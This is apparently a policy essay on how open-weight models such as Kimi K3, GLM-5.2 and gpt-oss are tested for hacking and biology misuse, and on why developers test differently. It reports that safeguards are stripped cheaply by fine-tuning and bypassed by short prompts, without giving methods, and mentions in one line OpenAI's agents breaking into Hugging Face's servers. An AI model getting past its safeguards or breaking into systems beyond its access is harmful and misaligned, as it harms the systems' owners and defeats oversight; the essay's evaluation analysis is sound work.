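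The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than the other open model in the study, DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was released. V4-Pro's lag on the range must therefore be longer than seven months. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

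A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps AISI had seen. If open models kept the same lag, they would match those two between August and November 2026, but AISI says its results don't predict whether they will. K3, which appeared in July, was still far behind the leaders.

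Price narrows the difference somewhat. At advertised rates, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help if V4-Pro fails at random, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

AISI measures the lag because it gives defenders time to prepare. Tests of today's closed models indicate what people may be able to do with open models a few months later, when nobody can monitor or ban users. A government can provide that warning without help from the open model's developer.

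### Who tests biology

The institutes have published much less about biology than about hacking. CAISI's account of K2 Thinking and the joint assessment of K3 contain no biology tests, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangers from its cyber results.

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models. However, CAISI's graders scored compliance and detail without checking whether the answers were correct. Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied accuracy by compliance to measure the safety gap, and of the two, CAISI measured only compliance. A model that gave detailed but useless answers would therefore have scored the same as one that gave equally detailed, correct answers.

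Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5 that Yong and colleagues published in April 2026. The researchers came from Brown University, the research centre Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program and elsewhere. They compared K2.5 with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on hacking, political censorship, general alignment, and misuse for CBRN weapons or explosives. K2.5 had similar dual-use abilities to GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 but refused far fewer weapons-related requests.

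The same evaluation shows that refusal scores can mislead. K2.5 initially refused 100% of requests on standard benchmarks of harmful requests. A developer that published only that figure would have made the model look as cautious as any closed one, although it refused far fewer of the requests that matter most for weapons than closed models did.

SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology tasks. It found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relies on reporting by TechCrunch. The model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. This is compatible with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, because the model never refused CAISI's longer practical tasks, which did not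 state one. Together, the results suggest that the wording of a request has a large effect on refusal rates.

Some of the widest biology comparisons come from competitors. To assess Beam, Reflection ran its biological knowledge tests on 12 other open models, including K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Each model answered in a single turn without tools, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The scores probably understate what an attacker could get with a web browser, since browsing helped gpt-oss a great deal in biology. Competitors test rival models to put their own in context, and they have no duty to continue.

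### Testing before the weights are out

Results from outside evaluators often arrive after the weights are public. CAISI published its results for K2 Thinking 36 days after Moonshot released the model, and it completed its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after that model's release.

The K3 assessment came earlier because Moonshot offered the model through its own services for 11 days before the weights were due. The institutes published within the first seven of those days, but their testing was narrower. UK AISI / CAISI say they ran a "selective set" of cyber evaluations because of the way K3 was hosted. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models, which are based on more tests. A week was long enough to establish that K3 was well behind the best closed models, but too short to look for the strongest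 hacking performance someone could get out of it.

Testing a hosted model also means testing something slightly different from what people will download. For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on rented servers. It warns that tests through a company's own service may give different results, especially for safeguards, since the company may add filters. This matters less for K3, because if the hosted version attempted offensive work with whatever protections Moonshot had in place, the weights alone are unlikely to be stricter. The institutes would have learned little about the weights if the hosted version had refused.

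Moonshot released K3's weights after the assessment, with no public sign that it had changed the model in response. The first visible change came three months later, when Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training. The July results may have contributed to that decision. China's draft export controls probably came too late to prompt it, unless Moonshot knew of them in advance.

At least one later audit used K3's published weights. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared those weights, run on a third party's servers, with Moonshot's own service. Agarwal's firm, Anzen Research, is small and little known, but its audit covers dual-use knowledge, resistance to jailbreaks and several kinds of misbehaviour more broadly than the joint assessment did. The comparison is flawed because Agarwal switched the model's reasoning on for Moonshot's service and off for the published weights,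 and only Moonshot's service had a filter. Readers therefore can't tell whether the filter or the reasoning caused any difference in behaviour.

AISI said before the release that it would test K3's public weights in the same way as GLM-5.2. No results from that test appear to be public yet. The two institutes updated their K3 post on 12 August, after the weights had come out, but the post still described a preliminary evaluation.

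The pattern continued with the next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) came out on 9 November, five days after Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. It reported that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but up to 99.4% once the researchers had bypassed its safeguards.

Outside tests that come too late for one release decision are still useful for the next, because they could supply the like-for-like comparison with other open models that Wallace and colleagues lacked for gpt-oss. If an institute tested the leading open models with their refusals removed and with access to a browser, every developer would have a better baseline than any has now.

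### Testing altered models

Outsiders who have a model's weights can easily make a version that rarely refuses requests. Yong and colleagues did this to Kimi K2.5 with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of an expert's time. According to Nexairi Mentis, refusals on standard benchmarks fell from 100% to 5%, and the model appeared to keep nearly all its abilities. OpenAI assumed its attacker would have a seven-figure budget, which is at least 2,000 times the cost of that computing.

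The government tests are surprisingly cautious, given how cheap it is to remove a model's trained refusals. CAISI tested no model with its refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. The omission probably made little difference to the hacking results, because GLM-5.2, like gpt-oss, rarely refused practical tasks. It matters more in biology, where testing a version of GLM-5.2 that answered every question, and grading the answers for accuracy, would have measured what the model knows.

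Training a model in new hazardous skills is harder, and no outside evaluator appears to have published such a test on a leading Chinese model. In its study of how far open models lag in cyber capabilities, AISI made no special effort to draw out the models' full abilities, and it thinks it slightly underestimated the open models as a result. The table summarises what the main outside tests covered.

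| Test | Timing | Hazardous fields | Refusals removed | Training in hazardous skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking | 36 days after release | Hacking | None reported | None reported |
| Yong and colleagues on Kimi K2.5 | After release | CBRN, explosives and hacking | Yes | None reported |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | 22 days after release | Hacking; refusals in biology | No | None reported |
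| AISI on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | After release | Hacking | None reported | None reported |
| UK AISI / CAISI on Kimi K3 | 4 days before the weights were due | Hacking | None reported | None reported |

AISI has staff who could do the testing, since the institute took part in the retraining attacks in *Deep Ignorance*. But the models in that study were much smaller than DeepSeek V4-Pro, and reinforcement learning at V4-Pro's size would need far more processors.

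The effort might be worthwhile for K3, which does very well on general benchmarks but much worse at hacking. The Decoder suggests that the gap may come from K3's training data. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so any such answers would contain little about hacking. Neither the accusation nor the explanation is proven. But if K3 is weak at hacking mainly because it saw few examples, an attacker could supply them, and the July scores would be a poor guide to how well K3 could hack after that training.

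The developer also has advantages that outsiders lack, such as Moonshot's unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro. Even a good prompt can raise scores. CAISI used a prompt from Z.AI for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. Z.AI had published that prompt, but a developer has good reason not to publish the best way to bring out a model's hacking ability.

### Are outside tests more credible?

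The strongest argument for outside testing is that a developer has an interest in the result. It chooses the tests, decides which scores to publish and earns money from the release. Z.AI, for example, claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own programming test, which no developer could have trained on. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.AI's other benchmark scores, which gave it some assurance that its set-up wasn't holding the model back.

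An institute can also give every developer's model the same test. This is much better than comparing model cards, where one company reports refusals and another reports capture-the-flag scores under different conditions. CAISI can even place models that took different tests on one scale, using a method from educational testing. It assumes that the chance of a model solving a task depends on the difference between the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

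p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

The method finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's charts, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead would solve it about 91% of the time. The method assumes that a single number can describe hacking ability. That assumption is weakest for K3, whose number is based entirely on flaws in one browser engine.

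The tests are less uniform than this suggests. CAISI's July report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points, but the joint assessment two weeks later gives 24%. Some detail of the test probably changed in between. K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is still meaningful because both scores come from the joint assessment, but comparing K3's score there with GLM-5.2's score in the July report would exaggerate the lead.

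Outside evaluators also differ in how much access they have to models. The government institutes tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, which an ordinary outsider can't do. SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing, according to The Next Web. Independent groups can therefore test open models more completely than closed ones, and a comparison between the two may reflect refusals as much as ability.

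Outside evaluators can have their own interests. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce and organises its reports around how Chinese models compare with American ones. Some of the K2.5 evaluators came through a programme named after Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of the comparison. These ties don't make the findings wrong, and sceptics can check them by downloading the same weights and repeating the tests. Closed models don't allow this kind of check, and open-weight models allow it only after release.

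### Who can stop a release

An outside evaluation could replace the developer's own decision only if a bad result had consequences. The joint assessment of K3 contains no pass mark and no recommendation about the weights, and Moonshot did not need the institutes' permission to publish them. A company can still correct a closed model after release, but it can't recall an open one. Yet The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models and apparently doesn't cover open ones.

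In August 2026, Z.AI announced that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI's criticism of GLM-5.2 a month earlier may have influenced the company, but Z.AI made the decision itself and chose the length of the delay. Two weeks is less time than CAISI took to assess GLM-5.2.

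Without a law, outside evaluators can influence whether a model is released only if the developer lets them. The developer would have to give them the weights in confidence, or at least a hosted version they can fine-tune, and wait for them to finish testing. It would also have to state beforehand what result would make it withhold the model. Thinking Machines scheduled outside tests of Inkling 2 Small before release, but did not state what result would make it withhold the model.

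## Why developers differ

Outside evaluators can rarely delay a release, so each developer mostly decides how thoroughly to test its models. OpenAI simulated an attack on gpt-oss, while Moonshot launched Kimi K3 with no misuse results in its launch post or model card. Money, the strength of the model, resources, legal duties and beliefs about openness could each account for much of this difference. These explanations lead to different predictions, which can be partly checked against the releases described so far.

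### The cost of a bad result

A hospital that downloads a model wants to know whether it reads patient notes correctly and how much it costs to run. An adversarial fine-tuning study measures neither, so the hospital has little reason to pay more for a model that has undergone one. If somebody later misuses the model, the victims will probably be strangers to both the hospital and the developer.

A bad result also has worse consequences for the developer when the weights are going to be public. Meta rated Muse Spark high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards, added the safeguards and launched it. The developer of an open-weight model with the same rating might have to give up the release, because it can't monitor private copies.

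Suppose a test costs c and has a probability p of finding that the model is too dangerous to launch as it is. Acting on that finding costs the company L. If it skipped the test and launched the dangerous model, it would lose B through lawsuits, blame and departing customers. Testing then pays if

p(B − L) > c, or equivalently B > L + c/p

Suppose, using invented figures, that a test costs $1 million and has a 5% chance of a bad result. Let B be the loss the company avoids by acting on that result, before subtracting the cost of its response. If the company can respond with $5 million worth of safeguards, testing pays once B exceeds $25 million. If it has to abandon a release worth $100 million, B must exceed $120 million. B is probably also smaller for open weights, because it is hard to trace an attack that used a private, altered copy back to the developer of the original.

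If money explains why developers differ, we would expect worst-case tests to be rare, and we would expect companies to test closed models harder than open ones and publish reassuring scores more often than worrying ones.

### Weaker models need less

Meta and Google can argue that a small model far below the danger level doesn't justify a simulated attack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts a version of this argument even though he supports mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. In a post for Anthropic, he welcomes industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

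If this explanation is right, testing should increase with capability, so the strongest open models would get the most testing and a company would test each generation more than the last.

### Closed models pay for the equipment

Adversarial fine-tuning requires computing power, specialists and hazardous test data, and a company that already tests closed frontier models has all three. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss this way, it already had much of the software and data it needed from building its closed products.

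OpenAI also knew how to work with models that don't refuse. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, covers the outside testing of GPT-5 in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). GPT-5 is a closed model that OpenAI launched in the same month as gpt-oss. The most access given to any outside tester included a version without safety filters and one that hadn't been trained to refuse. Attacking an open model extended work OpenAI was already doing, whereas a start-up would have to build or buy most of the equipment.

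Companies with closed frontier models should therefore test their open models hardest, and young companies should choose the cheaper checks.

### What the law requires

The EU comes closest to legally requiring developers to attack their own models. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations of model training. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code's safety chapter may show which norms will shape expectations elsewhere.

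The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that text. A company that signs must elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, and the listed methods include fine-tuning. To the extent that its case for release relies on safeguards, the company must also check that they withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads open weights can fine-tune them, so a signatory would be unlikely to satisfy these rules for an open model just by counting how often it refuses harmful requests.

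The code also calls for independent outside evaluators. They should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as an anti-refusal version if one exists. They should also have enough time, with a suggested minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations. The British and American institutes published their results on Kimi K3 after no more than seven days with the hosted model.

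A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The new model must score no more than trivially higher on relevant benchmarks. It must also not create a materially different route to harm, and its safeguards must not differ in any known way that is likely to raise the risk materially. This looks like the reasoning Google used for Gemma 3 and Meta for Muse Glimmer, but a change from hosted access to downloadable weights could violate the last two conditions. If monitoring made the earlier model acceptable, the exemption should not cover an open-weight one.

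Signatories send their full safety reports to the Commission's AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company could therefore comply in full and still appear to outsiders to have tested very little.

### Who signed, and which models count

The European Commission lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Anthropic as signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code restricts innovation, according to Euronews (2025). Thinking Machines and Reflection are not on the list, and TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was among the first signatories announced.

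Companies that didn't sign the code must still comply with the Act and show how they do so. For signatories, the European Commission says it will focus on whether they follow the code. Outsiders also apply the code to companies that didn't sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' methods with the code's rule on eliciting model capabilities. The eight include Meta, DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba, which had not signed.

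The EU duties began on 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. The AI Office can enforce them only from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Models released before the duties began, such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Fear of an EU fine therefore can't explain much about any release in 2025.

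Many open models may also fall below the threshold. A common estimate of training effort is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens for the main training run, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the threshold, though Beam's very large reinforcement learning run may have pushed the total above it. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. Each H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second in a common training format, so even at full speed the total would have been about 7.6 × 10^24, still below the threshold. Gemma 4 31B would have needed about 54 trillion training tokens to reach it.

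The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models because training runs keep growing. The threshold can also miss hazardous open-weight models, since a compact model such as Muse Glimmer can outscore much larger ones on hazardous knowledge.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. It doesn't require adversarial fine-tuning. The act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Gemma 4 31B would have reached California's threshold after training on about 540 trillion tokens. New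 York's RAISE Act, which also requires large developers to publish their safety plans, doesn't take effect until January 2027, so it did not apply to any release discussed here.

Companies also decide what their own promises cover. Meta's policy did not formally apply to Glimmer because the company did not count the model as frontier AI. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta published no assessment of Llama 4 against its earlier safety framework, which had not committed the company to publishing one.

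If law and promises drive testing, companies that have signed an agreement or made a promise should run the most thorough tests, and only on models that the agreement or promise covers.

### Beliefs about openness

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a group of companies sent a letter urging American policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) attributes the letter to the shock of K3, which performed nearly as well as leading American models at a fraction of the cost. The US government had been considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of copying American models.

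Nvidia's early copy of the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* has 25 signatories, including Meta and Reflection but not OpenAI or Google. Microsoft's later copy (2026) lists more than 270 organisations as of 3 August, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic or Thinking Machines.

The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered copies are hard to trace or reverse. Its main safety argument is that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that many outside researchers will find and fix faults that a single company would miss. It adds that closed models can also fail or be stolen, and that if a few companies control all of them, one failure could affect everyone. The letter praises evaluation and red-teaming, which it says openness makes possible, but it doesn't commit the signatories to any test before they publish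 weights.

Amodei replied for Anthropic within days. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would achieve little, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control over their own systems.

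He disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears it would help attackers more, because a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. He wants tests before release to settle such questions for both open and closed models.

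Developers have less reason to look for a model's faults before release if they expect outsiders to find them afterward, but those who share Amodei's fear of biological misuse have a strong reason to look beforehand.

These beliefs also tend to suit the businesses of the people who hold them. Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on, told Axios that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems" (*Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Anthropic sells access to closed models, though Amodei says that protecting American companies from competition has never been his aim. Both sides may be sincere, but their statements can't show whether their beliefs shaped their businesses or the reverse.

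### Predictions against cases

The table compares each explanation with six cases. "Yes" means the explanation would have predicted what the developer published, and "partly" means it accounts for some of it.

| Case | Published misuse testing | Cost of a bad result | Capability | Means | Law and promises | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Simulated attack, with scores | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Unclear |
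| Gemma 4 | No biology or hacking scores | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Inkling | Anti-refusal test, without scores | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Beam | About 40 pages on safety | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Kimi K3 | None in the launch post or card | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Muse Spark and Glimmer | Long report on the closed model, short card for the open one | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

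Model capability explains the differences between developers less well than one might expect, even though it is reasonable in principle to test more capable models more thoroughly. Moonshot launched one of the strongest open models without misuse test results, while Thinking Machines ran an anti-refusal test on the weaker Inkling. Google published less about Gemma 4 than about the far less capable Gemma 2.

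Google is also the hardest case to explain by a lack of resources, because it runs dangerous-capability evaluations on Gemini and could run them on Gemma and publish the results. Meta had just as little excuse with Glimmer, since it had recently tested Spark.

A young company's resources better explain which tests it runs than whether it tests at all. Thinking Machines did the cheaper half of what OpenAI had done. Reflection's training run shows that it had enough computing power, but both it and Moonshot may have lacked biologists and suitable data. Cost doesn't explain well why a company would skip an anti-refusal test, since outsiders removed the refusals from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for very little money.

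Laws and promises fit the cases in the table best, but mostly because they correctly predict that developers under no duty will report nothing. No law clearly caused a company in the six cases to run a test it would otherwise have skipped. OpenAI signed the EU code, but gpt-oss was probably below the threshold. OpenAI did have its own Preparedness Framework, and Reflection rated Beam under its own policy, the Open Safety Framework. But a company that writes such a policy has already decided to take the subject seriously, so the policy may reflect that decision more than it causes the testing.

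Thinking Machines' testing fits its beliefs well. The company wants powerful models in many hands but calls indiscriminate release unsafe. Reflection was an original signatory of the July letter and still wrote one of the longest safety chapters for any open model. A developer could therefore sign the letter and still do a good deal of testing, and the letter opposes restrictions but not evaluation.

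OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss and paid for a test attack whose results might have led it to cancel. This looks like the clearest exception to the cost explanation, but OpenAI's L in the formula was unusually small. It earned its money from closed models, so it could have dropped gpt-oss and kept its main business. A company that depends on open releases to win customers would have had more to lose. However, Gemma is also a sideline for Google, and Google published much less.

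Thinking Machines needed few extra resources for testing, though for a different reason. It sells fine-tuning through Tinker, so it already had the equipment. It also needed to know what customers might turn its models into.

### Whether safety can sell

Reflection put Beam's refusal rate in the abstract of its technical report, next to the model's size, speed and training effort. Companies put in an abstract what they most want readers to notice, so Reflection evidently thinks that refusing harmful requests helps Beam's reputation. It has good reason to think so, since a bank that runs a customer chatbot doesn't want it to explain how to commit fraud or to turn away honest customers. Reflection reports both how often Beam refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

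Training a model to refuse harmful requests can conflict with training it to comply with harmless ones. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, reinforcement learning raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and cut compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. A later stage recovered most of the lost compliance but reversed about half of the gain in refusals. Every developer has to choose how to balance the two goals, and customers notice needless refusals every day.

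Some customers, such as security teams investigating a breach, prefer models that refuse less. CBS News describes how Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, because the guardrails on closed models blocked its reverse engineering.

A good refusal rate helps sell a model for ordinary use, but it is almost no guide to what an attacker could do after removing the refusals. If this is the kind of safety that sells, developers have a commercial incentive to run the test that is least informative about worst-case misuse. That would fit both new American companies, which published refusal scores but no separate results for a version with refusals removed.

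Reflection did publish some results that don't flatter Beam, which suggests it wasn't interested only in advertising. On a test of practical work with dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open models and about twice the 31% reference score for human experts. But the next four models scored within a percentage point of Beam, which suited Reflection's argument that Beam adds no material risk beyond that of models already available.

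Some buyers may also want an alternative to Chinese models. Reflection says Beam advances the "Western open-weight frontier", and if the US government restricted Chinese models, American businesses that want to run their own models would need another supplier. Banks and government agencies in that market might ask for thorough safety documentation. But American suppliers could meet this demand without testing their models, so it encourages testing only if buyers ask for the results.

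Kimi K3 is evidence that many customers don't care about misuse testing. Its launch documents included no misuse results, but its performance and price still alarmed American competitors. Its developer, Moonshot, also seems to have felt little pressure from criticism of an earlier model. Mindgard, a security company, told CBS News that it had warned Moonshot about a way to bypass Kimi 2.6's safeguards and had heard nothing back. The silence could have other causes, but Moonshot would have had good reason to reply if its customers cared about such a report.

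Developers of open models share one strong commercial reason to test. *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that governments will panic and ban open weights after the first serious attack that uses them. If ten developers would each lose $50 million from such a ban, they have $500 million at stake together, but each counts only its own $50 million when deciding whether to pay for a test, and a careless rival could bring on the ban anyway. A letter against restrictions serves the same interest and costs almost nothing to sign. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads it as an attempt to counter any instinct in the US government to limit open models on safety grounds.

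Buyers may be willing to pay for safety, but that would give developers little extra reason to test for worst-case misuse. Buyers reward safe behaviour that they can see in their own use of a model. They have little way to see a test of what a stranger could do with another copy, so they have little reason to reward it.

### How much six cases can settle

Five causes, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways (2^5), and six cases can cover at most six of those combinations. Several causes also occur together. OpenAI had the means, a detailed safety policy and a business that did not depend on gpt-oss, so its thorough test could be due to any or all of these. Moonshot differs from OpenAI in resources, country, law and business model at once.

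Comparisons within one company are more useful because they hold much of this constant. Meta had much the same specialists and equipment when it tested Spark and Glimmer, so a difference in resources cannot be the main reason its account of Glimmer was shorter. But Glimmer was weaker, outside the scope of Meta's policy and harder to withdraw after a bad result. Any of these three differences could explain the shorter account.

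Moonshot changed its practice after K3 and published a hacking score for K3.1 Pro. Its country and its case for openness were the same, and its resources can't have changed much in three months. Outside pressure, such as the government tests of K3, or the new model's greater ability therefore explains the change better than a general lack of means or interest.

A further difficulty is that all six cases rest on documents. The share of its tests that a company makes public depends on two decisions:

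share of releases with published tests = share tested × share of tests published

Outsiders cannot distinguish a company that tests every model but publishes a fifth of the results from one that tests a fifth of its models and publishes everything. The five explanations affect the decisions to test and to publish to different degrees. A lack of specialists would stop a company from running a test, whereas fear of bad publicity would mostly stop it from publishing the scores. If Google did put Gemma 4 through the same evaluations as Gemini, it chose not to publish the results, and neither its resources nor the model's modest size explains much of that choice.

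OpenAI looked for the worst its model could do although no law or customer required it to, and Thinking Machines did so in part. This rules out the claim that companies do such testing only when forced to. But the cases are consistent with a weaker claim, that companies test and publish less when a bad result would prevent a release. Meta could provide a cleaner test of that claim by publishing Spark's weights. The model's capability and Meta's specialists would be the same, so neither capability nor means could explain a second safety report that was less thorough than the first.
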